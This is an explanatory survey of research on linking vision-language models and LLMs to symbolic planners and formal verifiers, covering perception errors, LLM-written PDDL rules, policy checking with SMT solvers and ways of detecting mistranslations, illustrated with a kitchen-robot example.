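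| Tasks | Grounding with a symbolic planner | Direct planning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, simple | 67 | 22 |
| Blocksworld, medium | 47 | 6 |
| Blocksworld, hard | 24 | 1 |
| **Blocksworld, all** | **46** | **9** |
| Household, simple | 11 | 58 |
| Household, medium | 1 | 27 |
| Household, hard | 3 | 18 |
| **Household, all** | **5** | **34** |

Grounding worked better than direct planning in Blocksworld but worse in the household tasks, and this was also true of stronger commercial models. GPT-5.2 solved 69% of the Blocksworld tasks by grounding and 13% by direct planning, but it solved 5% of the household tasks by grounding and 55% by direct planning. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not consistently improve the results.

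Accuracy on individual predicates explains much of the pattern. In Blocksworld, the stronger models were almost always right about whether one block was on another or one column was to the left of another. They did worse on `clear`, which the template phrased as whether a block was the topmost in its column, and some weaker models scored close to chance on it. Most of the predicates describe something visible, but `clear` means that no block is on top, so the model has to rule out every other block.

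On the household questions, even the best models were less than 90% accurate at judging whether one object was next to another, whether a container was open and whether something was within reach. The first and last judgments are partly matters of interpretation, because people can disagree about when two books are next to each other, and a photograph does not show how far the robot's arm extends. Across all predicates, the five selected models answered between 46% and 80% of the household questions correctly, depending on the model and the difficulty.

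Most of the errors in the household tasks must have begun with objects in view, because the simulator had supplied the hidden facts at the start and the system's questions covered only visible things. Merler and colleagues, however, attribute the failures partly to limited visibility.

The household scores for direct planning also need careful interpretation, because a model can do well there without using the images. Merler and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one and left the text unchanged. With InternVL3.5, the 38-billion-parameter model that scored highest in the screening, grounding fell to zero in both domains. Direct planning fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household. The household text includes the goal, such as putting a book on a shelf, and the locations of hidden objects, which is often enough for a model to guess the steps.

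Although the average didn't change, scores on simple and hard household tasks moved in opposite directions. Without images, the model solved five more of the 25 simple tasks, raising its score from 44% to 64%, and five fewer of the 25 hard ones, lowering its score from 20% to zero. Text alone seems to be enough for short tasks but not for long ones.

### A hundred and twenty chances to be wrong

An episode in ViPlan can require up to 120 answers. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent of one another, the probability that all *n* answers are correct is *p*ⁿ. For 120 answers:

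| Accuracy per answer | Probability that all 120 are correct |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 98% | 9% |
| 95% | 0.2% |

An agent with 95% accuracy would almost never get through a long task without an error, even though that accuracy would look excellent in an ordinary image recognition test.

The calculation underestimates the chance of success. A model that misreads a dark block will probably get several questions about that block wrong, so its errors cluster in some episodes and leave others free of them. Also, ViPlan's Blocksworld file includes predicates for left and right that its only action never uses, so a wrong answer about them does not affect the plan.

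How useful a vision-language model is to a planner depends on which facts it gets wrong as well as how many. On the hard Blocksworld tasks, the 38-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 both answered 98% of all questions correctly, but the larger one solved 60% of the tasks and the smaller one 8%. The larger model's mistakes were mostly about which block was on which, where it was 95% accurate, and it was almost perfect on `clear`. The smaller model was right about `clear` only 81% of the time, and `clear` is a precondition of every move.

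The household results are better than the formula predicts. At 80% accuracy, even 20 correct answers in a row would happen only about once in a hundred attempts, yet the grounding systems solved 11% of the simple tasks, so many of their errors must have been harmless.

### A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no"

Merler and colleagues also examined individual failures of the grounding method and found that most began with a wrong answer about a precondition. The consequences depended on whether the model wrongly judged the precondition met or unmet.

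In one Blocksworld episode, the plan required moving an orange block that was on top of its column, but the model answered that it was not on top. The planner therefore ruled out the move and found no other way to reach the goal, so the episode ended. In a household episode, the goal was to have two windows open. One was already open, but the model judged it to be closed because the panes lined up with the frame and it could see no gap. The planner then told the robot to open that window, which was impossible. An error like this can lead the robot to make the same attempt repeatedly.

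Making a new plan often doesn't help because the model is looking at the same scene. Merler and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which removes randomness, so the same question about the same image should get the same answer. Success rates hardly changed when they added a reminder of the earlier answers and a warning that one of them was probably wrong.

ViPlan scores a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" alike, since its simulator blocks impossible actions and leaves the scene unchanged. In a real kitchen nothing blocks the action, so a wrong "yes" about the top shelf does far more harm than a wrong "no". To judge the risk to the bowl, an engineer needs to know how often the model answers "yes" when the shelf is not clear, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Molmo and the AyaVision family were strongly biased toward "yes", and DeepSeek-VL2 toward "no". Merler and colleagues measured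 accuracy separately for true and false facts but left the figures out of the paper to save space.

### Five ways to write the file

He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, studied systems that produce a whole problem file. They gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters, a domain file, an instruction and one or more images. They compared five pipelines:

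- The model writes the file in a single call.
- The model first describes the scene in English, then writes the file.
- The model first lists the objects and the facts that hold between them (a scene graph), then turns the list into a file.
- The model names the objects, a program generates every possible fact about them, and the model marks them all true or false in one call.
- The same, but with a separate call for each possible fact.

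The last pipeline uses yes-or-no questions much as ViPlan does, but only to write the initial file. The models also wrote plans directly as a baseline.

The tests used an existing set of 10 simulated Blocksworld problems and two new sets. For BLOCKSWORLD-REAL, the team arranged real blocks in a robotics laboratory in 102 ways and moved a camera on a robot arm around them. The model received four frames from each sweep, with the blur, poor colour and background clutter of an ordinary robot camera. ALFRED-MULTI has 150 simulated household tasks, such as heating food in a microwave, with four to six images per task on average.

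Every file from every pipeline compiled, so the planner could always read what the model had written. To check whether the files were also true, He and colleagues compared them with reference files, measuring precision (the proportion of the model's facts that are correct) and recall (the proportion of the correct facts that the model included). Recall was consistently lower than precision for objects, initial facts and goals. In one of the GPT-5.2 pipelines, 89% of the initial facts were correct, but the files contained only 80% of the facts they should have. In another, every object in the files was real, but a third of the relevant objects were missing.

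The models typically erred by leaving out facts. For a single block on the table, the file needs both `(ontable x)` and `(clear x)`, but the models often wrote only one of them. The planner then had no legal way to pick up a block that was visible in the scene. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when working from text, where it left out the fact that b1 was on the table.

He and colleagues treat omissions as more serious than false additions. They argue that a file with most of the right facts and some false ones may still produce a plan, only a less efficient one. That is true when the plan never uses the false facts. But if there is a bowl on the top shelf, the false fact clear(top-shelf) can lead to an efficient plan that fails because the shelf is occupied.

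All five pipelines clearly beat direct planning, on both models and all three sets of problems. The pipeline that asked about each fact separately did worst. Describing the scene in English first helped Qwen3-VL, apparently by making up for weaker perception, but GPT-5.2 did as well or better when it wrote the file in one call. Qwen3-VL was much worse at initial facts than at objects or goals, so its main difficulty was seeing how things were arranged. GPT-5.2 was about as good at initial facts as at goals, which it read from text. He and colleagues conclude that stronger models have largely closed the gap on simpler scenes but still struggle when they must combine several views of a complicated one.

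The form of the intermediate text also affected which facts the model captured. In one Blocksworld scene, the English description got one stack of blocks right and another completely wrong. The scene graph listed every block that was on the table but missed many facts about which blocks were clear or on top of others.

### Why the household results disagree

In ViPlan, direct planning beat grounding on household tasks by 34% to 5%, but grounding did better in the study by He and colleagues. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so weaker models alone can't explain the difference. Their set-ups differ in several ways, some of which favour direct planning and others grounding.

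The most obvious difference is in the images. He and colleagues used the simulator's own records to select pictures that together showed every relevant object. In effect, the house had already been searched and the right cupboards opened. The robot in ViPlan saw only one view at a time, often from an awkward angle.

The protocols also differ. He and colleagues had the model read the scene once and then ran the planner. ViPlan's grounding systems had to answer questions before and after every action, which gave them many more chances to make an error. For direct planning, ViPlan had the easier protocol. It let the model recover from failed actions, while He and colleagues asked for a complete plan in one attempt, so a single bad step ruined it. ViPlan's direct planners also received the locations of hidden objects as text, and the test with blank images showed how well they could plan from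 text alone.

Grounding does well when a few good pictures show everything relevant, and direct planning does well when the robot can try things without penalty and the text contains most of the answer. Neither study shows that one approach is better for household robots in general.

A later test suggests that ViPlan's pattern also depends on the model. Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026), in *SYMBOLIZER*, reran ViPlan's two methods with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheap commercial model, and both rankings reversed. In Blocksworld, direct planning solved 96%, 92% and 44% of the simple, medium and hard tasks, compared with 80%, 20% and 0% for grounding. In the household, direct planning solved 8%, 0% and 0%, compared with 44%, 48% and 0% for grounding. Azirar and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the cheaper model, but that doesn't explain why some scores went up.

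### Restricting what the model can write

Azirar and colleagues built SYMBOLIZER to get whole states from a model without the usual errors of form. The model first lists the objects and chooses a type for each. Then, for each fact it writes, it must pick the arguments from the listed objects of the right type. This prevents it from calling the same block "red" in one line and "red square" in the next, or claiming that a shelf is on a carton. SYMBOLIZER works from a handful of examples, and nobody has to list the possible facts in advance.

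Two Gemini models recovered every fact correctly from photographs of real blocks. They did worse on a simulated kitchen with small objects. The larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.85 there, and Flash Lite had 0.70. The restrictions guarantee that every fact is well formed, so the remaining errors are false or missing facts.

On ViPlan's Blocksworld tasks, SYMBOLIZER with Flash Lite solved 100%, 100% and 76% of the tasks at the three levels, far more than the yes-or-no method with the same model. This suggests that a model can see more than its answers to separate questions show. However, SYMBOLIZER also used worked examples and tried out actions in a simulator instead of relying on a domain file, so the improvement can't be attributed to the format alone. Its household scores of 92%, 88% and 40% provide little evidence about vision, because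 in those tests the system received the state of the house as text.

Letting the planner correct the model can make problem files solvable without making them more accurate. Azirar and colleagues also ran ViLaIn, an older system that writes a problem file from an image and tries again if the planner reports an error. On a set of cooking problems, two retries raised the proportion that the planner could solve from 70% to 90%, but the accuracy of the objects, facts and goals did not change. ViLaIn doesn't process the scene again when it retries, so the feedback pushes it towards files that have a plan, whether or not they describe the kitchen accurately.

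### Letting the robot look around

If household tasks are hard because one view doesn't show enough, the robot could collect more views before it plans. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small Qwen3.5 models in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld.

The model first explores the scene, proposing facts from each image and choosing where to go or which container to open next. A control program records a proposed object location as a fact only if views from several positions support it or a physical test succeeds, such as briefly picking the object up and putting it back. A proposal without such support can prompt another look. Once the program has the facts the goal requires, the planner searches for a plan using only actions whose preconditions hold.

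| Method | VirtualHome (% solved) | ALFWorld (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Explore, then plan symbolically (4 billion parameters) | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Explore, then plan symbolically (27 billion) | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Explore, then let the model plan (27 billion) | 59.0 | 16.9 |
| Direct planning (27 billion) | 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Direct planning (Gemini 3 Flash) | 91.0 | 50.8 |

In the third row, the model had the same facts as in the second row and could reason at length, but good facts were not enough without the symbolic search. Gemini 3 Flash came close in VirtualHome, where no successful plan was longer than eight steps, but not in ALFWorld, where some took 30.

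These results largely remove ViPlan's case against grounding in the home, at least in simulation. But the model had some help. A fixed program translated each goal from the benchmark's annotations, so the model never had to interpret a request, and the simulator reported whether each action had worked. Picking things up to test a guess is also safer in simulation than in a real kitchen, where a glass bowl could break. Most of the models tested in these studies are small or date from 2025, so their error rates are probably higher than those of the best current models.

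Each run ends with a single version of the scene, which the planner treats as certain. Azran, Navat and Keren instead keep a probability for each fact in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026). Albinhassan and colleagues traced every failed run to its earliest cause. All the failures in VirtualHome and about four-fifths of those in ALFWorld came from a missing or wrong fact about the scene. In a typical case, a fork blended into the tabletop unless the camera came close, so it was missing from the initial state and no plan could use it.

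## What changes when the model also writes the rules?

If the model misses a fork in a photograph of a tabletop, one plan fails. The model may see the fork in the next photograph, and the planner's rules are still right, because in most of these systems an expert wrote the domain file by hand. Some systems now also have a language model write the rules, such as action models, safety requirements or company policies. If one of these rules is wrong, the system judges every case by a faulty standard.

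Suppose a language model writes the kitchen robot's domain file from a description of what the robot can do, and leaves one condition out of `place`:

```
(:action place
  :parameters (?i - item ?s - shelf)
  :precondition (holding ?i)
  :effect (and (on ?i ?s)
               (not (holding ?i))
               (not (clear ?s))))
```

This time the robot perceives the shelves correctly. The bottom shelf is still full of jars, and the problem file lists only the top shelf as clear. The planner can now choose between two one-step plans, one of which is `(place milk bottom-shelf)`. A validator finds holding(milk) among the starting facts, applies the action and gets {on(milk, bottom-shelf), clear(top-shelf)}, which satisfies the goal. It reports that the plan is valid, and the robot pushes the carton into the jars.

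Because the rules for `place` no longer require a clear shelf, the validator's approval of a `place` step confirms only that the robot was holding the item. A better camera would not fix this. In the method Merler and colleagues tested, a vision-language model answers questions before each action, but those questions would not help either, because the system takes them from the preconditions and would no longer ask whether the shelf is clear. The same file will be used for tomorrow's eggs and next week's shopping, so the check will be missing then too.

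Safety requirements can go wrong in the same way. If the model translates "never put the milk on a shelf that isn't clear" as □(place_top → clear_top) and omits the bottom shelf, synthesis will produce a controller that provably satisfies the formula but may still put the milk among the jars.

Rules do change more slowly than facts, which makes them easier for a person to check. Nobody can check every fact a robot picks up during a day, but someone who knows PDDL could read this action in a minute and notice what is missing. How much that helps depends on how long the rules are and whether anyone reads them.

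### Writing the actions from a description

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* tested how well models write both PDDL files when given only English text and the names and parameters of the actions. Huang and Zhang kept correct versions of the files hidden from the models. They counted a problem as solvable if the planner found a plan from the generated files, and as correct if that plan also worked with the hidden files.

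They also varied the wording of the descriptions. The heavily templated ones spell out every precondition and effect, for example that picking up a block requires "clear block, block on table, arm-empty". The natural ones contain roughly what a person would say, for example that the arm can move only the top block of a stack. The table gives the number of solvable problems out of 100, followed by the number of correct ones.

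| Model | Blocksworld, templated | Blocksworld, natural | Logistics, templated | Logistics, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 / 89 | 64 / 60 | 33 / 13 | 20 / 2 |
| o3-mini | 94 / 94 | 79 / 68 | 55 / 47 | 43 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 / 84 | 83 / 81 | 64 / 64 | 51 / 9 |

The templated descriptions differ from the domain file only in syntax, so a user who could write one would hardly need the model. Huang and Zhang make this point themselves. Natural wording leaves out what a human reader would take for granted, including many preconditions. People don't explain that a block with another block on it isn't clear, or that a full shelf has no room for milk.

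As the last column shows, the planner produced plans from 51 of the file pairs DeepSeek-R1 wrote, and 42 of those plans failed under the real rules. A validator using the generated files would have accepted them. Huang and Zhang checked 20 of GPT-4o's failures on natural Logistics by hand. All 20 had errors in the domain file, and 17 had a wrong precondition. On natural Blocksworld, only 2 of 20 failures had errors in the domain file, probably because Blocksworld is one of the most familiar examples in the field.

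These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores are out of date. The open-weight models that Kagitha and colleagues tested could already write domain files good enough to beat direct planning, and the best current models are stronger. The difference between the two numbers in each cell still matters. Anyone can count how often a planner finds a plan, but counting how often the plan is correct requires the hidden files, which someone who needs a model to write the rules doesn't have.

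### Testing the rules against a simulator

Researchers can test a generated domain file by its consequences even without a correct one to compare it with. *Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two vision-language models, one to write the rules and one to predict what actions will do. The system receives a picture and an English description of the rules, such as those of a game in which a player crosses a frozen lake without stepping into a hole.

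1. The smaller model describes the layout of the picture, and the larger one (GPT-4o) writes both PDDL files.
2. A program checks that the syntax is right and that the two files fit together.
3. The system generates random sequences of actions that are possible under the new rules, and the smaller model predicts whether each would work. It also does the reverse, trying sequences that the smaller model considers possible under the new rules.
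4. GPT-4o receives a description of each mismatch and revises the files. The cycle repeats until the two agree and the planner finds a plan.

Testing in both directions matters because rules can be too loose or too strict. Let *a* be the share of the simulator's sequences that the new rules allow, and *b* the share of the new rules' sequences that the simulator allows. The system scores a domain file by the harmonic mean of *a* and *b*, 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*). The faulty `place` action permits everything the correct one does, so *a* would be 1. If a quarter of the sequences it allows put something on a full shelf, *b* would be 0.75 and the score about 0.86. An overly strict precondition would lower *a* instead.

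Across six grid-world games, the system solved 70.0% of problems when the pictures had a familiar style and 54.1% when the style was new. The best alternative, which used GPT-4o's first draft of the rules, solved 30.7% and 32.3%. Each domain file was used for 100 new problems, so a bad one could cause many failures. In two of the games, Sokoban and Package, the first drafts solved none of the familiar-style problems. Revision raised those scores to 55.8% and 75.2%.

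The simulator is itself a learned model. It predicted the results of action sequences correctly about 86% of the time in familiar styles and 88% in new ones, so its errors may produce a mismatch with correct rules or a match with incorrect ones. Hao and colleagues had also trained it on 430,000 examples from the same six games. The system therefore got information about the true rules from the training data, even though it had no access to the games when it wrote the files.

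A further test changed the rules of the frozen lake. The simulator handled rewordings and some modified effects, but one variant added a freezing mechanic that should make the player skip the next action. The simulator explained this rule correctly 71% of the time but never applied it when predicting what would happen. This kind of check is therefore weakest for rules unlike any the simulator has learned, which is where an independent check would be most useful.

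### Giving a model checker the plan and the property

When a language model writes a domain file, it supplies the rules and a planner produces the plan. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the language model translate an entire planning problem and a proposed plan into input for the model checker NuSMV. The facts become true-or-false variables, the starting situation sets their initial values, and each action becomes an update that happens only if its preconditions hold. A counter takes the program through the plan one step at a time. The language model also writes the property to check, ◇goal, which means that the goal eventually holds.

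They used a simplified task from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, where the goal is only to determine whether a given plan is valid. For comparison, the same models also judged the plans without a formal step.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | No usable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checker | 52.06 | 34.61 |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgment | 80.37 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Translation and model checker | 95.89 | 6.87 |
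| GPT-5 | Direct judgment | 99.59 | 0 |

The accuracy figures exclude the cases in the last column. If those count as failures, the accuracy of GPT-5 with the model checker falls to about 89%. For both models, adding a formal check made the verdicts less accurate. With the checker, GPT-5 was mostly too strict. Of the plans it passed, 99.4% were valid, but it rejected almost 7% of the valid plans.

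Ramani and colleagues still favour the formal route because direct judgment comes with no guarantee. That is a fair reason if someone will inspect the formal model. If no one does, the guarantee covers a text written by the same language model whose judgment it is supposed to replace. The researchers also found cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed verification but didn't fully reflect what the plan was meant to do. These cases don't show up in the accuracy score, since a wrong formal model can still lead to the right verdict.

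*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies specification as the bottleneck in making agents safe for much the same reason. Translators get the syntax right far more often than the meaning, and a successful check of a mistranslated specification gives false assurance.

### Turning a policy into logic

Many rules are written in documents such as refund policies, benefit regulations and device requirements. To check whether something complies with them, researchers often translate the rules into statements for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, did this for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. One part of their system holds the legal rules,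 which a language model helped to encode, and another holds the agency's claims in a particular case. The solver then checks whether the claims are compatible with the rules. A misread income limit would affect every letter the system checks, rather than only one applicant, as a misread claim does.

Amazon Web Services sells a checker of this type for chatbots, called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives fuller results. In the first stage, the checker splits a policy into passages, uses a language model to turn each into variables and rules, and merges these into one policy model, which experts can then correct. In the second stage, three language models independently translate a chatbot's answer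 into a premise and a conclusion. The solver marks the answer valid only if the conclusion follows from the premise and the policy.

The paper's example shows what the solver adds. A park charges $37.50 in the low season, takes 40% off for people over 65, then adds a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. A visitor over 65 therefore pays $35.75, so a chatbot tells one who has $35.40 that it isn't enough. But visitors can also buy credits that cost 60 cents and count as a dollar each, in exchange for a smaller discount. With $15 of credits, the total comes to $35.34. The solver found this cheaper option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

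The main result is a soundness above 99%, where soundness means one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. The checker made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% by this measure, and this one approves very little. It passed 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, a recall of 14.9%. About one in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong.

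Much of the lost recall comes from requiring all three translations to agree. With a single translation, the checker approved 317 valid answers and 27 invalid ones, for a soundness of 98.4% and a recall of 28.0%. An and colleagues defend trading recall for soundness, arguing that a false promise to a customer is worse than a referral to a human agent and that the checker's feedback lets a chatbot revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers marked valid from 9% to 46%. The method would not suit a company that needs most good answers approved on the first attempt.

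The three-way agreement also covers only the chatbot's answer. All three translators use the same policy model, so if one of its rules is wrong, they can still agree and the solver will apply the wrong rule. Catching errors in the policy model depends mainly on a person. In a case study on Ryanair's refund policy, the generated rules denied a refund to anyone whose flight operated without them, but granted one to anyone denied boarding. The solver exposed the conflict when someone asked about a passenger who was denied boarding and whose flight left without them. After several person-hours of corrections, soundness on 62 test cases rose from 96.8% to 100% and recall from 25% to 45.5%. The perfect soundness score is weak evidence because only 18 of those cases were answers the checker should have refused, and the team had used most of the tests while making the corrections.

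### Auditing requirements for a dialysis machine

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) apply their system, VERIMED, to the rules themselves. It translates 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood, into a single model for an SMT solver. A typical requirement has the form *p ⇒ q*, such as "if the infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm sounds." No correct formal version of the requirements exists for comparison, so VERIMED relies on two signals.

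The first is the counterexample, a machine state that satisfies all the requirements but breaks the claim being tested. The solver searches for such a state, and if none exists, the claim follows from the requirements. Otherwise, the solver returns the state with actual values for the pressures, flows and alarms. In the kitchen, a user could test the claim that the robot never puts milk on a full shelf. Under the faulty `place` rule, the solver would return a state with the milk in the robot's hand, the bottom shelf full and the action allowed. Anyone can see that this is wrong without reading PDDL, but only if someone thinks to test that claim.

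Counterexamples are also good feedback for a language model. Hall and Eiers wrote 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation and let Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its rejected answers up to five times. With no feedback, its final accuracy was 55.4%. A list of the violated requirements raised this to 80.0%, and adding the counterexample raised it to 98.5%. But an answer counted as accurate if it followed from the generated model, so if a requirement is wrong in that model, the same feedback will steer the answers towards the error.

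A solver can also check whether the requirements contradict one another, but this check reveals little. Hall and Eiers planted a plausible safety fault in each of the 64 requirements, one at a time, and all 64 altered sets passed. One fault reversed the rule that the machine must disconnect its filter from the dialysis fluid and sound an alarm when the fluid falls below 33°C. Rules of the form *p ⇒ q* rarely contradict one another, because a state in which no *p* occurs satisfies them all. VERIMED did catch 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each altered rule with the translation of the original, and an engineer whose first translation is faulty has no correct version to compare it with.

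### Comparing independent translations

The second signal is agreement, and it needs no reference version:

1. VERIMED has the language model translate the same requirement five times, with the randomness turned up.
2. For each pair of translations, the solver looks for a state that one allows and the other forbids, in both directions. If there is none, the two are equivalent, however differently they are written.
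3. If there is one, that state shows exactly where the readings part.
4. The model receives these states and rewrites the English sentence. The cycle repeats until all five translations agree, and a person reviews the new wording.

One requirement keeps the fluid's temperature "within 33 to 40°C". Some translations might include the endpoints and others exclude them, and the solver would then return exactly 33°C as a case where the translations differ. VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements this way, and all 12 had a single reading after being rewritten.

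When two translations of a sentence differ in meaning, that is strong evidence that either the model has made a mistake or the sentence is ambiguous. The disagreement alone doesn't show which. More careful translation will fix a mistake, but an ambiguous sentence has no single faithful translation, so someone with authority over the text has to decide what it should mean.

VERIMED's rewrites show how easily a model can make that decision unnoticed. Two requirements set the amount of air that triggers detection at 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400". At exactly 200, both apply. The rewrite assigns 200 to the first range, which is the more cautious choice but still decides how a medical device behaves. Another requirement has a pump deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite says "at exactly the set rate" and drops the volume. All five translations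 of the new sentence agree, so only the human review at the end could catch the omission.

Ambiguity of this sort is common. Ryanair's policy offers a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the late flight qualify. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking contracts against company policies, found vague wording to be a bigger obstacle than reasoning. Tightening the rules before checking contracts raised single-run accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. Tightening a vague rule means choosing what it requires, so it matters that lawyers can edit the tightened rules.

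Benchmarks have the same problem, since the reference translation of an ambiguous sentence is only one person's choice of reading. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares several translations into temporal logic, removed 48.43% of the data in the standard datasets because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. On the two most strictly filtered sets, its system scored 96.4% and 100%. These scores are weak evidence of how the system would do on a refund policy, because real documents aren't filtered this way.

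### Agreeing on the wrong reading

Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Five translators who made independent mistakes would seldom all make the same one, but five samples from one model share its training, the prompt and the list of variables, and probably its habits. A model asked to formalize "put the milk on a clear shelf" might take "clear" to mean "completely empty" all five times, in a household where it means "with room for a carton". The solver would find the five versions equivalent, and the robot would refuse a half-empty shelf. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that a model tends to settle an ambiguity by choosing the most common reading, and the stronger that tendency is, the less disagreement there is to detect. The 52 requirements that VERIMED didn't flag may include some that the model misread consistently.

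Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, studied when agreement among translations is a good sign that they are right. They sampled ten translations of each text, grouped the equivalent ones and measured how evenly the samples were spread across the groups. When nearly all the samples fell into one group, that group was likely to be right. When they were more spread out, the right translation was sometimes in the second-largest group, and when they were scattered, group size was no longer a reliable sign of correctness. Picking from the largest group still beat picking at random.

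In their results, taking more samples did not help the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on a set of logic problems with known answers. It got 42.7% right with one attempt and the same share with ten, even though a problem counted as solved if any of the ten was right. On the other 57%, all ten translations were wrong. If those ten also matched one another, as the lack of improvement suggests they often did, they would have passed a test of agreement.

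Using different models, as Amazon's checker does, should make shared mistakes less likely. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, tests another method, the round trip, on two Texas legal codes. A model translates a sentence into logic, translates the logic back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver compares the two logical versions, and the paper treats a match as evidence that the translation is faithful.

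All 64 of VERIMED's requirements passed this kind of check. However, the solver does not compare the result with the original sentence, so it cannot detect a condition lost in the first step. The faulty `place` rule would come back as "the robot can put an item it is holding on any shelf", and formalizing that sentence would reproduce the faulty rule. A person comparing the new sentence with the original would be more likely to notice that "clear" was missing.

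## Which translation errors do the formal checks catch?

A language model can drop a condition from a goal as easily as from a rule. Suppose that the jars are gone, both shelves are clear, and someone tells the kitchen robot: "Put the milk away but leave the top shelf free." The robot has the correct, hand-written domain file. A faithful problem file would contain these lines:

```
(:init (holding milk) (clear top-shelf) (clear bottom-shelf))
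(:goal (and (on milk bottom-shelf) (clear top-shelf)))
```

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, put each generated problem file through five checks, in this order:

1. A parser compares the file with the grammar of PDDL.
2. A conformity checker compares it with the domain file. Every object must be declared, every predicate must exist in the domain, and each must have the right number and type of arguments.
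3. A planner compares the goal with what the actions can achieve from the starting facts.
4. A plan validator compares the resulting plan with both files.
5. A critic, which is another call to a language model, compares the problem file with the original instruction.

Only the critic uses the instruction. The other four checks would give the same result on this file even if the user had asked for the milk to go on the top shelf.

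### Three mistranslations

| Check | Misspelt predicate | Milk in two places | Top-shelf condition dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Conformity checker | **Caught** | Passes | Passes |
| Planner | Already rejected | Passes | Passes |
| Plan validator | Already rejected | Passes | Passes |
| Critic | Already rejected | May catch it | May catch it |

Suppose the model writes `(cleer top-shelf)` in the goal. The brackets balance, so the goal parses, but the domain file declares no predicate called `cleer`. The conformity checker rejects the problem file and can report the undeclared name, which makes the error easy to repair.

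The model may also spell everything correctly but add `(on milk top-shelf)` to the starting facts while the robot is still holding the milk. Each fact is well formed, and the planner returns `(place milk bottom-shelf)`. The validator's replay ends with {on(milk, top-shelf), on(milk, bottom-shelf), clear(top-shelf)}. This state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid, even though the milk is now on both shelves and the top shelf still counts as clear. The domain file has no rule that an item can be in only one place.

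An exclusion rule, which lists pairs of facts that can't both be true, would catch a file that puts the milk in two places. Planning researchers call such pairs mutexes. Many planners compute mutexes themselves to speed up their search, but these don't catch the error because they depend on the file's initial state. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) counts a pair as a mutex only if no possible initial state contains both facts, so a file that puts the milk in both places stops that pair from being a mutex.

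The rules for checking whether an initial state makes sense have to come from somewhere other than the file under test. *NeSIG* (2023), a method for generating planning problems, calls a problem consistent if its initial state makes sense, and uses explicit rules to test this separately from solvability. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* builds the conditions for a legal initial state into the domain, so that a wrongly specified one has no plan. Someone has to write these rules, but only once per domain.

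For the last error, suppose the model forgets the top shelf and writes the goal from the robot's original errand:

```
(:goal (or (on milk top-shelf) (on milk bottom-shelf)))
```

Every formal check passes even though the translation dropped a condition from the goal, and the planner can choose `(place milk top-shelf)`. A solvable task stays solvable when a goal condition is dropped, because every plan that reaches the full goal also reaches the weaker one. An exclusion rule doesn't catch the error either, because the file describes a possible kitchen.

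*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives exact terms for this. Let ⟦η⟧ be the set of behaviours the user intends and ⟦ψ⟧ the set that the formal text admits. The text is sound if everything it admits is intended (⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧) and complete if it admits everything intended (⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧). The goal without the top-shelf condition is complete but unsound. No program can test either property directly, because only the user knows ⟦η⟧.

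The planner catches errors that make the goal unreachable, such as the missing fact about block b1 in GPT-4's first translation. But when the planner finds no plan, either the file is wrong or both shelves are full, and its output doesn't show which.

### How Planetarium compares two problem files

With a correct file to compare against, a program can test for all three errors. Comparing the text line by line would be too strict, since two files can describe the same task in different words. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, devised a test that allows for this:

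1. It turns the starting facts and the goal of each file into graphs. Every object and every fact becomes a node, and labelled edges join each fact to its objects.
2. It adds to each goal any fact that must be true whenever the robot reaches that goal from that start.
3. It looks for a one-to-one matching between the objects of the two files that makes the graphs identical.

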